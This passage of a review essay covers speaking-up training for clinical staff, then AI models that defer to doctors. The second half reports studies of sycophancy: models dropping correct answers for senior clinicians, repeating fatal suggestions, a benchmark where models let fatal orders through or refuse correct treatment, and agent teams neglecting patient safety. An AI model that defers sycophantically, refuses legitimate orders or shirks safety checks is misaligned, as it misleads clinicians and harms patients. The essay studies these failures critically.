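| Respect for the person's experience | Certainty about the consequences of speaking up |
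| The repercussions they expected | Getting a second opinion or help |

Participants saw familiarity as both a help and a hindrance, much as Swiss cancer staff found a well-known colleague easier to correct but also had a relationship to protect. They also thought that having a formula for speaking up helped, yet those who had just learned one did no better than those who hadn't. A formula also doesn't help an anaesthesiologist who is unsure whether there is a problem, or who hasn't realised that this is the moment to use it.

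### More from nurses, less from residents

A course can change who speaks up without much changing how often the team speaks up. *Speaking up for patient safety* (Weiss, 2014) describes a training programme for 20 nurses and 20 residents in anaesthesia at a Swiss teaching hospital. On five training days, the teachers discussed the barriers to speaking up and had participants practise the two-challenge rule in a role play. In one example, a senior doctor plans a spinal anaesthetic for a patient whose blood has too few platelets to clot safely. On five other days, the teachers covered leadership and situational awareness but did not stress speaking up.

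Each nurse then worked with a resident on a simulated case in which a confederate, such as a surgeon, did something that could harm the patient. Raters counted how often the nurse and the resident each raised a concern or suggested an alternative.

| Average number of remarks | Taught to speak up | Not taught |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 1.33 | 0.36 |
| Resident | 1.78 | 2.64 |
| Nurse and resident together | 3.11 | 3.00 |

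After the training, the nurses spoke up more and the residents spoke up less, so the total hardly changed. Weiss suggests that the residents may have held back to let the nurses speak. The nurses may also have spoken first and left the residents with nothing to add. Even with the same total, a pair in which both people speak up may be safer than one that relies on the resident, because either may be the one who notices the danger.

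The difference between nurses and residents in the effect of training could still be due to chance. Weiss reports a p-value of 0.05 for it, but the test statistic gives a value nearer 0.06. The researchers also assigned the training by day rather than at random.

### Repeated practice and small breaches

Beginners might gain more from repeated practice than from a lesson. In *Training novice anaesthesiology trainees to speak up for patient safety* (2019), Daly Guris and colleagues followed 22 new trainees through four simulated cases during a week-long boot camp and randomly assigned half to an extra taught session on speaking up. Observers scored the trainees' behaviour without knowing who had attended the session.

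Scores rose over the week in both groups, and the extra session did not significantly affect the rise. At follow-up, the trainees who had attended it still held more assertive attitudes, while the others' attitudes had returned almost to their starting level. The session may therefore have helped attitudes last, but it didn't detectably change what trainees did.

The rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because every trainee did the simulations and there was no group without them for comparison. New trainees learn a great deal of anaesthesia in a week, and by the fourth case they may also have worked out that every case contained something to object to. With 11 people in each group, the study could also easily have missed a useful effect of the taught session.

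Minor lapses are a harder test in one respect, because people have less reason to risk an awkward moment over them. Schmutz, Grande and Sax (2022), in *U Can't Touch This*, had two-person anaesthesia teams put a simulated patient to sleep while a confederate doctor broke minor hygiene rules. No participant spoke up. All 20 teams then had a lesson on hygiene, and eight also discussed what stops people from speaking up and learned a simple formula for doing so. When the teams repeated the task, those eight spoke up 13 per cent more than the other 12.

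If this means that 13 more people in every hundred spoke up, that is about two of the 16 people in those teams. The conference abstract reports no significance test and does not explain how the researchers assigned the teams. Teaching the comparison teams about hygiene was a good idea, though, because it makes it less likely that the trained teams spoke up more only because they had learned the rules the doctor was breaking.

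### Two schools in Alberta

The most informative trial followed students for months. *A multi-institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up* (Violato, Stefura and colleagues, 2024) recruited 52 second-year respiratory therapy students from two Canadian colleges, the Northern and Southern Alberta Institutes of Technology. The researchers told the students the study was meant to improve their speaking-up skills.

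Twenty-five of the students, chosen at random, first played a computer simulation at home. In it, they treated a patient with a severe asthma attack and could finish only by using CUS to persuade a doctor to give the right care. They could replay it as often as they liked. All the students then had classroom teaching on speaking up.

About two weeks after the computer simulation, each student met a senior anaesthetist who, like the doctor in Violato's earlier experiment, would not stop trying to intubate. A student had to make three explicit challenges within about three minutes to succeed. The anaesthetist dismissed the first two.

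A second test followed three to six months later, after the students had worked in hospitals. A doctor was putting a line into a patient's artery while the student checked the ventilator. The doctor broke sterile technique in three increasingly blatant ways: using unclean gloves, laying the line on a pad that wasn't sterile and reusing it, and finally throwing the line into a bin and taking it out again. He politely dismissed two challenges and gave way to a third.

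| Students who challenged successfully | Failing intubation | Breaches of sterility |
|---|---|---|
| Had played the computer simulation | 18 of 23 (78%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Had not played it | 19 of 27 (70%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| SAIT | 19 of 20 (95%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| NAIT | 18 of 30 (60%) | 9 of 22 (41%) |

The computer simulation made no significant difference in either test. In the first, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 16 percentage points worse with the simulation to 32 points better, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible. Students may have learned some vocabulary from the simulation. At SAIT, nine of the students who had played it used at least one CUS phrase with the anaesthetist, compared with six of those who hadn't (p = 0.03). But almost every SAIT student challenged him successfully anyway. In the second test, only three of the 34 students used any part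 of CUS.

Fewer students challenged successfully the second time. Of the 25 students who succeeded in the first test and came back for the second, nine failed it, so dropouts don't explain the fall. They may have forgotten what they learned. The second situation was also less urgent, with no falling oxygen level, and Violato and colleagues suggest that students may have thought CUS unnecessary there. A better test of forgetting would give half the students the first scenario again after six months and the other half the new one.

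#### One committed instructor?

The gap between the schools was much larger than the gap between students who had and had not played the computer simulation. SAIT students also took less time to challenge the anaesthetist successfully (an average of 70 seconds, compared with 89) and asked fewer questions before doing so.

The researchers hadn't expected this, so they asked SAIT's teachers what might explain it. The teachers described an instructor who often ran simulations and had encouraged students to challenge authority from the start of the programme. The researchers then asked NAIT's staff whether anyone there had a similar role, and found no one.

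This explanation is exploratory, as Violato and colleagues acknowledge. They started from SAIT's good result and looked for something at SAIT that could explain it, but any two schools differ in many other ways, including whom they admit and what else they teach. Even if such an instructor made no difference, the school with one would still do better about half of the time. The p-value of 0.006 for the first test is good evidence that the schools differed, but not of why.

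The instructor also took part in the study's simulations at SAIT, so some students may have been trying to please a familiar teacher. In the second test, some SAIT students worked in pairs because of scheduling, and having a classmate there may have made it easier to object.

Violato and colleagues go further in their conclusions and describe continuing mentorship as necessary. They compare the problem to one posed by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who found that pupils with a personal tutor did far better than pupils in ordinary classes and asked how schools could match those results. The idea is plausible, and a committed teacher already on the staff costs little. To test it, researchers would need perhaps 20 schools, half of them chosen at random to appoint an instructor as a mentor, and testers whom the students had never met.

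### Looking at an error without seeing it

In the videos of the second test, Violato and colleagues noticed some students looking straight at the doctor while he broke sterile technique. He asked students to adjust the pad on which he had laid the line, and he rustled the rubbish as he reached into the bin. Students who said nothing carried on with their work as if nothing had happened.

In the discussions afterwards, these students could not remember the breaches. Once somebody described what the doctor had done, almost all of them could explain why it was wrong, but they insisted they hadn't noticed it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, in which people concentrating on one task can miss something unexpected in plain view. The students were busy with the ventilator and had no reason to expect a doctor to take a line out of a bin.

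Some students, like Hofling's nurses, may have been trying to hide that they were afraid to speak up. But the videos support the students' account better than interviews alone could, and the students had less reason to be embarrassed than a nurse on a real ward.

Only five of the 34 students noticed the gloves and six the pad, while 15 noticed the bin. One of the 12 SAIT students noticed the gloves, compared with four of the 22 from NAIT, and one noticed the pad, compared with five from NAIT. Whatever made SAIT students readier to challenge a doctor doesn't seem to have helped them notice the subtler breaches, though these numbers are very small.

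A script can't help somebody who has missed the error. If, hypothetically, ten of the 15 students who failed the second test had not noticed the error, training in wording or courage could raise the number who challenged successfully from 19 to at most 24 out of 34 (71 per cent). Violato and colleagues recommend training in situational awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing where it will lead, but they did not test such training.

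### Practice in virtual reality

Virtual reality headsets let staff practise alone, repeatedly and without an audience. Two Korean studies published in 2025 compared them with ordinary teaching.

Jeong and Kim (2025), in *Development and Evaluation of a “Speak-Up” Program for Patient Safety*, built ten scenarios from interviews with experienced nurses. In one, a nurse mishears a colleague and prepares to run three litres of saline into a patient's vein when it was meant for washing out the bladder. At one university, 28 nursing students played the scenarios in a headset, while 28 students at another discussed three of them in groups of four. Each session lasted 150 minutes.

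Afterwards, both groups rated themselves higher on speaking up, with no significant difference between them. The discussion groups gained more confidence about clinical decisions and improved more on the two other measures, both about patient safety. The researchers drew lots to decide which university would use the headsets so, as in Alberta, any difference between the groups could be due to differences between the schools.

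The students did less well inside the headset. At most 57 per cent of them spoke up adequately in any scenario, and in one only 11 per cent did. The share who said nothing ranged from 7 to 86 per cent. Jeong and Kim believe that the students improved with repetition. Silence was less common in the hardest scenarios, which came last, than in the easiest (at most 39 per cent, against at most 82 per cent). But each scenario contained a different error, and the errors in the later ones may have been easier to spot. The discussion groups took no comparable test.

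Jeong and Kim see the lack of social pressure as an advantage of headsets, and it may be one for a first attempt. Yet many students kept quiet even without a real colleague to offend, which suggests that they had trouble recognising the danger or knowing what to say. Headset practice could help with both, but it may do less to reduce fear of a real surgeon. Some students admitted that they might have hesitated in a real situation.

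Hur, Choi and Jung (2025), in *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program*, studied 36 new nurses at one hospital. The first 18 to join had a lecture, a video and a discussion, and the next 18 practised the two-challenge rule and CUS in a headset. Six weeks later the headset group had better attitudes towards working with doctors. The two groups did not differ significantly in how clearly the nurses thought they communicated or in how many mistakes they reported.

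The headset group had 200 minutes of training and the other group 110, so the extra time could account for its better attitudes. Six weeks is also too short for 36 nurses to show a change in errors. A longer count would still be hard to interpret, because Hur and colleagues asked nurses about mistakes they had made or recognised, and a nurse who becomes more alert may report more. The study did not measure whether anybody spoke up.

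### Better answers, same behaviour

Training tends to look more effective when it is assessed with questionnaires than with staged errors. Jeong and Kim questioned their students immediately after the session, before any of them had returned to a ward. The answers could show that students felt more willing to speak up, but not whether they would behave differently at work.

The Swiss nurses and residents in Weiss's study also answered questions on the day of their training. Both professions reported making more suggestions than before, whether or not their course had covered speaking up, and found the two courses about equally useful. Their answers did not show that the nurses taught to speak up had become more vocal than other nurses, while the residents taught to speak up had become less vocal than other residents.

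People can report high confidence about speaking up even when none of them do it. Before the training in the hand hygiene experiment, participants rated their confidence about speaking up at 5.5 out of 7, although none of them had objected to the doctor's lapses. The rating did not change after the training. A hospital relying on this questionnaire would have concluded that its staff didn't need the training and, afterwards, that it had had no effect.

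O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed 14 attempts to improve speaking up or psychological safety in health care, published up to 2018. They found mixed results and too few objective measures. In one study, by O'Connor and colleagues, interns (doctors in their first year after medical school) watched videos in which senior physicians described situations that had tested their assertiveness as interns. The interns' attitudes towards speaking up to seniors were more positive after the training than before it, but their behaviour in exercises with actors did not significantly improve.

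The review also includes a more hopeful study, in which Thomas and colleagues taught a range of team skills and then watched participants manage a simulated resuscitation. Trained participants asked more questions, shared more information and asserted themselves more often than a comparison group. These habits are useful, but many of them don't involve challenging anyone. Four years after the review, Violato and colleagues still described the benefits of training as unclear.

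### Why some trials found a benefit

Not all the null results mean the same thing, because the comparison groups had very different amounts of training.

| Study | Participants | Compared with | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pian-Smith and colleagues | Anaesthesia residents | Their own earlier performance | Better |
| Friedman and colleagues (2017) | Anaesthesia residents | General teamwork training | Better |
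| Raemer and colleagues | Practising anaesthesiologists | No workshop until after the test | No significant difference |
| Weiss | Anaesthesia nurses and residents | A course that did not stress speaking up | Nurses spoke up more, residents less |
| Daly Guris and colleagues | New anaesthesiology trainees | Simulation without the taught session | No significant difference |
| Schmutz and colleagues | Two-person anaesthesia teams | Hygiene lesson only | 13% more speaking up |
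| Violato and colleagues | Respiratory therapy students | Classroom teaching without the computer simulation | No significant difference |

Daly Guris and Violato tested whether adding one component improved a course that all participants took, so the course may still work well without it. Raemer's result is more discouraging, because the comparison group had not yet taken the workshop when the researchers tested them.

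The most obvious difference between Raemer's trial and the two that succeeded is the participants' experience. People who have practised for 15 years have settled habits, and 50 minutes is not long to change them. Residents also usually have to challenge a supervisor, whereas Raemer's anaesthesiologists did not have to challenge a boss. A script for overcoming deference may not much help someone who is embarrassed to correct an equal. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving residents and their seniors the same workshop and having both challenge the same colleague.

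Raemer's trial found no benefit even though the anaesthesiologists took the workshop and the test within the same course. Longer delays probably weaken the effect of training, since skills fade without practice, but none of these trials varied the delay while keeping the test the same. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation advises that staff need deliberate practice to become good at combining advocacy with inquiry, and that the two-challenge rule needs to be an organisation's policy. A single workshop usually provides little deliberate practice and doesn't change the organisation's policy.

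Results also look better when the test resembles the lesson. Pian-Smith's residents knew that they would have chances to speak up, and Friedman's had been taught to challenge a supervisor before they faced a scenario that called for it. In Alberta, the computer simulation and the failing intubation both involved a patient short of breath and a stubborn doctor, and many students used CUS. Hardly any did when the doctor was polite and the danger was an infection. The second test is more relevant to hospitals, which need staff to use the skill in situations that the course never covered.

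These trials provide little evidence about training senior clinicians. A confederate instructed to brush off the first two challenges will do so however well the junior words them, so the experiment measures only what the junior does. AHRQ's *Tool*, the official American guide to the two-challenge rule, also makes the person who is challenged responsible for acknowledging it. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe one study, by Sayre and colleagues, in which senior staff appeared in videos telling nurses that they expected and supported speaking up. The nurses' survey scores rose, while those of a comparison group did not.

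Training both junior and senior staff could improve error correction by more than the two separate gains added together. Suppose juniors raise 40 per cent of the errors they see and seniors act on half of those concerns, so that 20 per cent of the errors get corrected. Training the juniors might increase the share of errors they raise to 60 per cent, and training the seniors might increase the share of concerns they act on to 75 per cent. Training one group alone would raise the share of errors corrected to 30 per cent, while training both would raise it to 45 per cent. A trial could test this by randomly assigning wards to train juniors, seniors, both or neither, then recording how many concerns staff raised and what the senior clinician did about each.

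## AI advisers that defer to doctors

A doctor who asks a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, for a second opinion puts it in much the same position as a resident. The doctor has final responsibility for the patient, decides what to tell the model and can ignore its answer. Approval also shapes how both behave, because senior doctors assess residents and developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

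### How ratings can reward agreement

Developers commonly show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then build a second program, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and adjust the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this process makes a model agree more with users who are wrong. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the simplest case, every answer that agrees scores $\Delta$ points higher than every answer that corrects the user, and

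$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\beta\Delta}$$

where $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. With $\beta\Delta = 1$, a model that agreed with 20 per cent of false beliefs would end up agreeing with 40 per cent, while one that agreed with 1 per cent would rise only to 2.7 per cent. The training amplifies a tendency that the model already has.

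Shapira and colleagues also tested whether real reward models favour agreement. For factual questions on which a user had stated a mistaken view, they compared the scores of 64 replies that agreed with the user with those of 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. On those questions a reward model is like the supervisor who has no answer sheet and marks residents by his or her own opinion. Correction scored higher on most of the others, so the same training would make a model less sycophantic there.

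### The same answer from different ranks

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small language models questions from American medical licensing exams. Under each question they added a line saying that a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician thought a particular wrong answer was correct. The wrong answer was the same whichever person was named.

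Accuracy fell further with each step up in rank. The first-year student's hint had almost no effect, but with the physician's hint Llama-3.1-8B got only 15 per cent of the questions right, Qwen3-8B 29 per cent and Gemma-2-9B 34 per cent. The effect of rank is plain whichever baseline is used, but the size of the fall is unclear. The paper gives a baseline of roughly 60 per cent, but also describes counting only questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, which would make the baseline 100 per cent.

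The researchers also examined the layers through which the models process text. The physician's hint made little difference until a late layer, where the model began to favour the wrong answer over the right one. In Gemma, a simple classifier could identify the right answer from the model's internal activity more than 90 per cent of the time without a hint, but only about 5 per cent of the time when the hint had changed the answer. Joswin and colleagues call this erasure of knowledge, which seems too strong. In one of their examples, Gemma reasoned correctly that a diabetic patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate, then chose the physician's option, in which it was high. This seems closer to the behaviour of Violato's students, who read the falling oxygen level aloud but let the doctor carry on.

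Larger models also gave more weight to an expert. In *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026) added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer to exam questions. The user either wrote only "I think the correct answer is" and the wrong option, or also claimed to be a medical expert. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that each model changed to the suggested wrong one, minus an allowance for random changes. In the last column, the doctor's expertise appears in the software developer's standing instructions to the model, and the user makes only the plain suggestion.

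| Model | Plain suggestion | User claims expertise | Expertise in standing instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3% | 17% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4% | 27% | 10% |
| Kimi K2 | 3% | 15% | not reported |
| Mistral Large 3 | 10% | 31% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 0% | 5% | 2% |

The paper's text puts GPT-5.2 at or below 5 per cent even with an expert, but its table gives 17 per cent. Moving the statement of expertise to the standing instructions removed much of the effect. But the wording also changed, from "I am a medical expert" to "You are an assistant to a medical expert", so we can't tell whether the placement or the wording made the difference.

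*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 308 exam-style cases in which the clinician was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. It measured how often a model that had disagreed with the clinician switched to the clinician's answer.

| Model | Answer from a student | From a resident | From an attending | From a specialist in the field |
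|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 3.2% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 3.1% | 4.4% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 5.4% | 7.4% | 14.4% |

These rates are far lower than the title suggests, and even a specialist failed to change the models' answers at least 85 per cent of the time. But rank also affected how the models used correct advice. When a specialist gave the right answer, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 10.1 points. When a medical student gave it, accuracy was lower than with no advice, by 3.2 points for GPT-4o and 4.2 points for Claude Sonnet 5. A model can therefore defer to specialists as a junior clinician might, while dismissing students as a senior one might.

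Medical training may not protect a model from this kind of pressure. In *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) put 16 models that interpret medical images under seven kinds of social pressure, including correction by an expert. Specialist medical models changed 70.5 per cent of their correct answers on average, compared with 43.6 per cent for commercial general-purpose models. These rates are inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which pressure had already changed a model's answer. The researchers also compared different models rather than the same model before and after medical training, and the medical models were less accurate to begin with.

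### When the doctor gives reasons

Doctors usually explain what they think, and an explanation sways a model much more than a doctor's title does. When Zhu and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was wrong and named another answer, it abandoned 1.2 per cent of its correct answers. This rose to 3.8 per cent when they added a physician's authority, 31.2 per cent when they added a plausible but fabricated argument, and 38.7 per cent when they added both. GPT-4o had written the fabricated arguments itself, which may have made it unusually easy to persuade. Genuine arguments helped more than fabricated ones harmed, raising the share of mistakes the model corrected from 19.6 to 93.5 per cent.

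In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on harder cases, 61 of them from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first worked alone, then saw a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and was told to do its own analysis. A poor list, which lacked the correct diagnosis, made the models an average of 5.4 percentage points less likely to include that diagnosis. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and zero for Gemini 3 Pro on its highest reasoning setting. A good list, which contained the correct diagnosis, made the models 20.4 points more likely to include it, but part of that gain must be copying.

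The poor lists also contained next steps that physicians had rated for potential harm. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 77.8 per cent of the potentially fatal steps at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro, on the same high setting, repeated 11.1 per cent.

The researchers then argued with each model, making the case for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one if it was right.

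| Model | Gave up a wrong diagnosis for the right one | Gave up the right diagnosis for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-80B, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, least reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, more reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

The gap between the columns is a better measure of whether a model can tell a good argument from a bad one than a low figure in the right-hand column, because a model that never changed its mind would score zero there. The gap is widest for GPT-5 with the least reasoning (41 points), about half that for GPT-5 with more, and close to zero for GPT-4o. The extra reasoning made GPT-5 harder to mislead but also harder to correct, so a hospital that chose a model only because it resists doctors' mistakes could end up with one that also ignores their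 valid corrections.

### Letting orders through and refusing them

Experiments on people rarely include correct orders, so they can't measure how often juniors would object to them. *ClinAuth*, a benchmark presented in 2026, includes correct orders. In its simulated hospital, a model reviews an attending physician's treatment decisions and controls access to the electronic patient record. Across 20,000 simulations, "frontier models" that the abstract doesn't name let through fatal errors in 37.33 per cent of the harmful cases and refused correct treatment in 17.08 per cent of the control cases.

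The benchmark used roughly equal numbers of harmful and correct orders, but most orders on a real ward are correct. Suppose again that 20 of a hospital's 1,000 orders are wrong. At these rates, the models would stop about 13 of the 20 wrong orders and refuse 167 of the 980 correct ones, so more than nine in ten refusals would be mistaken. Staff would soon learn to override the refusals. A mistaken query would do far less harm than a mistakenly locked record.

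The 37 per cent also doesn't measure deference alone. A model may let a fatal order through because it defers to the attending or because it fails to recognise the danger. Researchers could separate the two by showing the same model the same orders with no name attached.

The newest models named in these studies of advice to doctors are Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5, which Zhu's team tested in August 2026. Both still gave more weight to senior clinicians than to students. Developers have since released stronger models, and the percentages may not apply to them. The order of the ranks seems more likely to last, because it appeared in every model that Joswin's team tested and, with one small exception, in the models that Zhu's team tested.

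### Models and people at the five steps

AI models and junior staff are most alike at the second of the five steps from error to correction, which is judging whether an action is an error.

Staff miss some mistakes because they are busy with their own tasks. A model answering an exam question has every relevant fact and no other task. But on a ward, it has only what somebody has typed or a device has recorded, so it can't see that a patient's face is blue or that a doctor is taking a line out of a bin.

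Some of the German anaesthesia staff kept quiet because they assumed the attending knew best. The models that changed their answers for a physician but not for a student show a similar pattern. The researchers never told the models how much to trust each rank, so they must have learned the ranking in training, probably from text in which physicians are usually right.

A resident deciding whether to speak up weighs the benefit against the risk to a reference or a working relationship. A model has no career to protect, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it fears the doctor. Its developers have in effect weighed speaking up against staying silent in advance. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of what medical chatbots leave out, warns that if training penalises dangerous statements heavily but omissions hardly at all, a model scores better by withholding advice. Experience on the ward can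 similarly teach residents that speaking up is penalised more than staying silent.

Unlike a nurse, who can stay silent, a model asked for an opinion has to give one. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic under escalating pushback. They found that whether a reply follows a "Yes, but..." or "Yes, and..." pattern may predict sycophancy better than specific phrases do. A "Yes, but..." reply is polite but still expresses disagreement, much like a clear suggestion with a reason.

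The more serious problem is that a deferential reply looks like an independent opinion confirming the diagnosis, whereas a nurse's silence does not. In the earlier illustration, agreement from an independent junior cut the chance that the senior was wrong from 10 per cent to under 4. If a model always repeats the doctor's answer, its agreement leaves the chance at 10 per cent. If it repeats the answer half of the time and otherwise gives an independent answer as accurate as the junior's, agreement lowers the chance only to about 7 per cent. The doctor sees the same agreement in all three cases.

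Doctors may accept advice from an AI model too readily, even though consultants often fail to take in a nurse's warning. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with a deliberately wrong suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

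### Remedies that researchers have tried on models

#### An independent answer first

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial with 70 doctors, reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). Some doctors saw a GPT-4 system's analysis before giving their own, and others entered their own answers first. The system had instructions to analyse each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its list of diagnoses still included all three of the doctor's 48 per cent of the time when it answered second, compared with 3 per cent when it answered first.

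This was an unplanned analysis of a small sample, but the difference is too large to be chance. It shows that being told to think independently is a poor substitute for not having seen the other person's answer. The effect on the doctors' results was less clear. Doctors scored 85 per cent when the system went first and 82 per cent when it went second, which is not a significant difference. With conventional resources alone, they scored 75 per cent. But on final diagnoses and next steps, those who saw the system's answer first scored 8.9 points higher.

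Letting the model go first exposes the doctor to its mistakes, as happened with the mammogram readers. A hospital could avoid this, and also keep the model from deferring to the doctor, by giving the model only the facts of the case, storing its answer, and showing it once the doctor has committed to a diagnosis. An independent opinion is easier to get from a model than from a resident, who has usually heard the consultant's opinion on the ward round. Everett's trial didn't test this arrangement, so its benefit is conjecture, but the results with the doctor first and with the model first make it promising.

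A model that has already seen the doctor's opinion can try to set it aside. Xu and colleagues told models to write a summary of the medical facts, leaving out any social pressure, and to answer from the summary. GPT-4o's resistance score was 69 per cent with this method and 27 per cent when it only reasoned step by step. But MedDR, one of the medical models, scored 35 per cent with the summary and 56 to 58 per cent with simpler instructions.

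#### Inviting disagreement

Medical students objected far more often to a surgeon who had asked for their opinion than to one who had told them to save their questions. In the closest test with AI models, Lopez and colleagues put "I am not confident in my reasoning" before a clinician's list of possible diagnoses. GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis in 75.5 per cent of runs when it worked alone, but in only 65.1 per cent when it was given a poor list without this warning. Adding the warning to a poor list closed the gap for both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than when it worked alone. The warning did not remove the benefit of a good list for any of the three models.

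The models were still unsafe with the warning, and GPT-5 repeated many of the most dangerous suggestions. An admission of doubt also differs from an invitation to speak up, because it presents the doctor's opinion as weaker evidence. The doctors who most need correcting are often sure of themselves. Software could add the sentence to everything a doctor enters, and these results suggest that would do little harm, but the sentence would sometimes be untrue.

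Telling a model not to be sycophantic is less reliable. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this instruction had little effect on a small Qwen model, which still favoured the user over another party, but made GPT-4.1 overcorrect and become biased against the user. A course that made staff challenge every order would overcorrect in a similar way.

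#### Citing a rule

A nurse who disagrees with a surgeon has more than her own judgement to rely on if she can point to a protocol. Zhu and colleagues tested a similar kind of support for GPT-4o, using 216 cases that the model had answered correctly. The model deferred in 22.0 per cent of trials when three physicians unanimously backed a wrong answer, and in 24.1 per cent when a hospital review committee backed it. Adding one sentence saying that the current guideline supported the model's original answer cut these rates to 0.7 and 1.3 per cent.

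But the model never looked up the guideline, and the researchers mentioned it only when the model was right. The sentence citing the guideline might equally lead the model to keep a wrong answer. A fair test would include cases in which the guideline supports the physicians and others in which someone misquotes it. Until then, giving a model access to the text of guidelines seems wiser than telling it that a guideline supports its answer, but that is also conjecture.

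#### Naming someone responsible

Airlines give one pilot the duty to monitor the other. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested a comparable duty in teams of AI agents (language models that use software tools to carry out tasks). One agent acted as project manager and eight wrote code for a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both.

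Teams tended to save money in ways that were worse for patients. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by a team than for programs written by one agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and small for two weaker models. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program. When they found that it missed patients, they were less likely to fix it, and many treated the problem as someone else's responsibility.

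Putting one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change anyone's code, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points across the five models. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. Neither telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety nor having the agents review each other's work reliably helped. Similarly, under the manual, every crew member at Portland was supposed to speak up, but apparently nobody had the specific job of watching the fuel.

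Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and the safety lead had uneven results without the written specification. The experiment included no doctor and no senior colleague making a mistake. It supports naming a safety lead in a team of agents, but it is conjecture that giving one model the sole job of looking for harm in a doctor's plan would help.

A title could also backfire, because a safety lead's mistakes might go unchallenged. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents reviewed another agent's antibiotic plan for severe pneumonia. They rejected the plan when that agent had no stated rank, but accepted it when the researchers introduced the agent as an authority, even with a warning that authorities can be wrong. One possible safeguard is an agent whose job is to dissent. *Consistent but Biased* (2026), a study of AI agents that chair clinical discussions,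 cites evidence that medical agents settle on an answer too early without a dissenter on the team.

#### Asking the same model many times

Some remedies for models have no human counterpart. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This filter reduced the share of potentially fatal suggestions repeated by the models from 32.1 to 5.3 per cent and kept 73.1 per cent of the helpful steps. A doctor would notice a smaller improvement than these figures suggest, because the 32.1 per cent counts any suggestion that appeared at least once in 20 runs, and a doctor normally sees only one run. With the filter, GPT-4o still repeated 29.6 per cent of the potentially fatal suggestions, down from 77.8 per cent.

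### The case against the analogy

It can be reasonable for a model to give more weight to a senior clinician. Suppose a specialist is right 90 per cent of the time and a model 71 per cent, about GPT-4o's score on Zhu's cases. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the specialist will be right in nearly three quarters of their disagreements. A model aiming only for accuracy should then usually switch to the specialist's answer, and GPT-4o's switching rate of 12.8 per cent would seem too low. Joswin's team made every hint wrong, so giving weight to rank could only count against the models.

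This objection is sound if the doctor wants the most accurate answer. But a doctor who wants a check on their opinion needs to know the answer the model would have produced without seeing that opinion. A differing answer from the model, like one from a resident, is valuable even when the senior doctor is probably right.

The models also differ from people in ways that deference to rank doesn't explain. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the same objection to GPT-4o for ten turns, it changed 22.7 per cent of its correct answers at least once for a user who simply disagreed, but only 8.3 per cent for a senior physician. All ten models in Kim and colleagues' study gave way more easily on questions with a clear answer than on ambiguous diagnoses, whereas hospital staff find it easier to speak up when the clinical situation is clear. In Lopez and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up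 a right diagnosis more often when the clinician gave no reasons (73.9 per cent) than when they gave some (42.9 per cent), while GPT-5 with the least reasoning gave one up more often when the clinician gave reasons.

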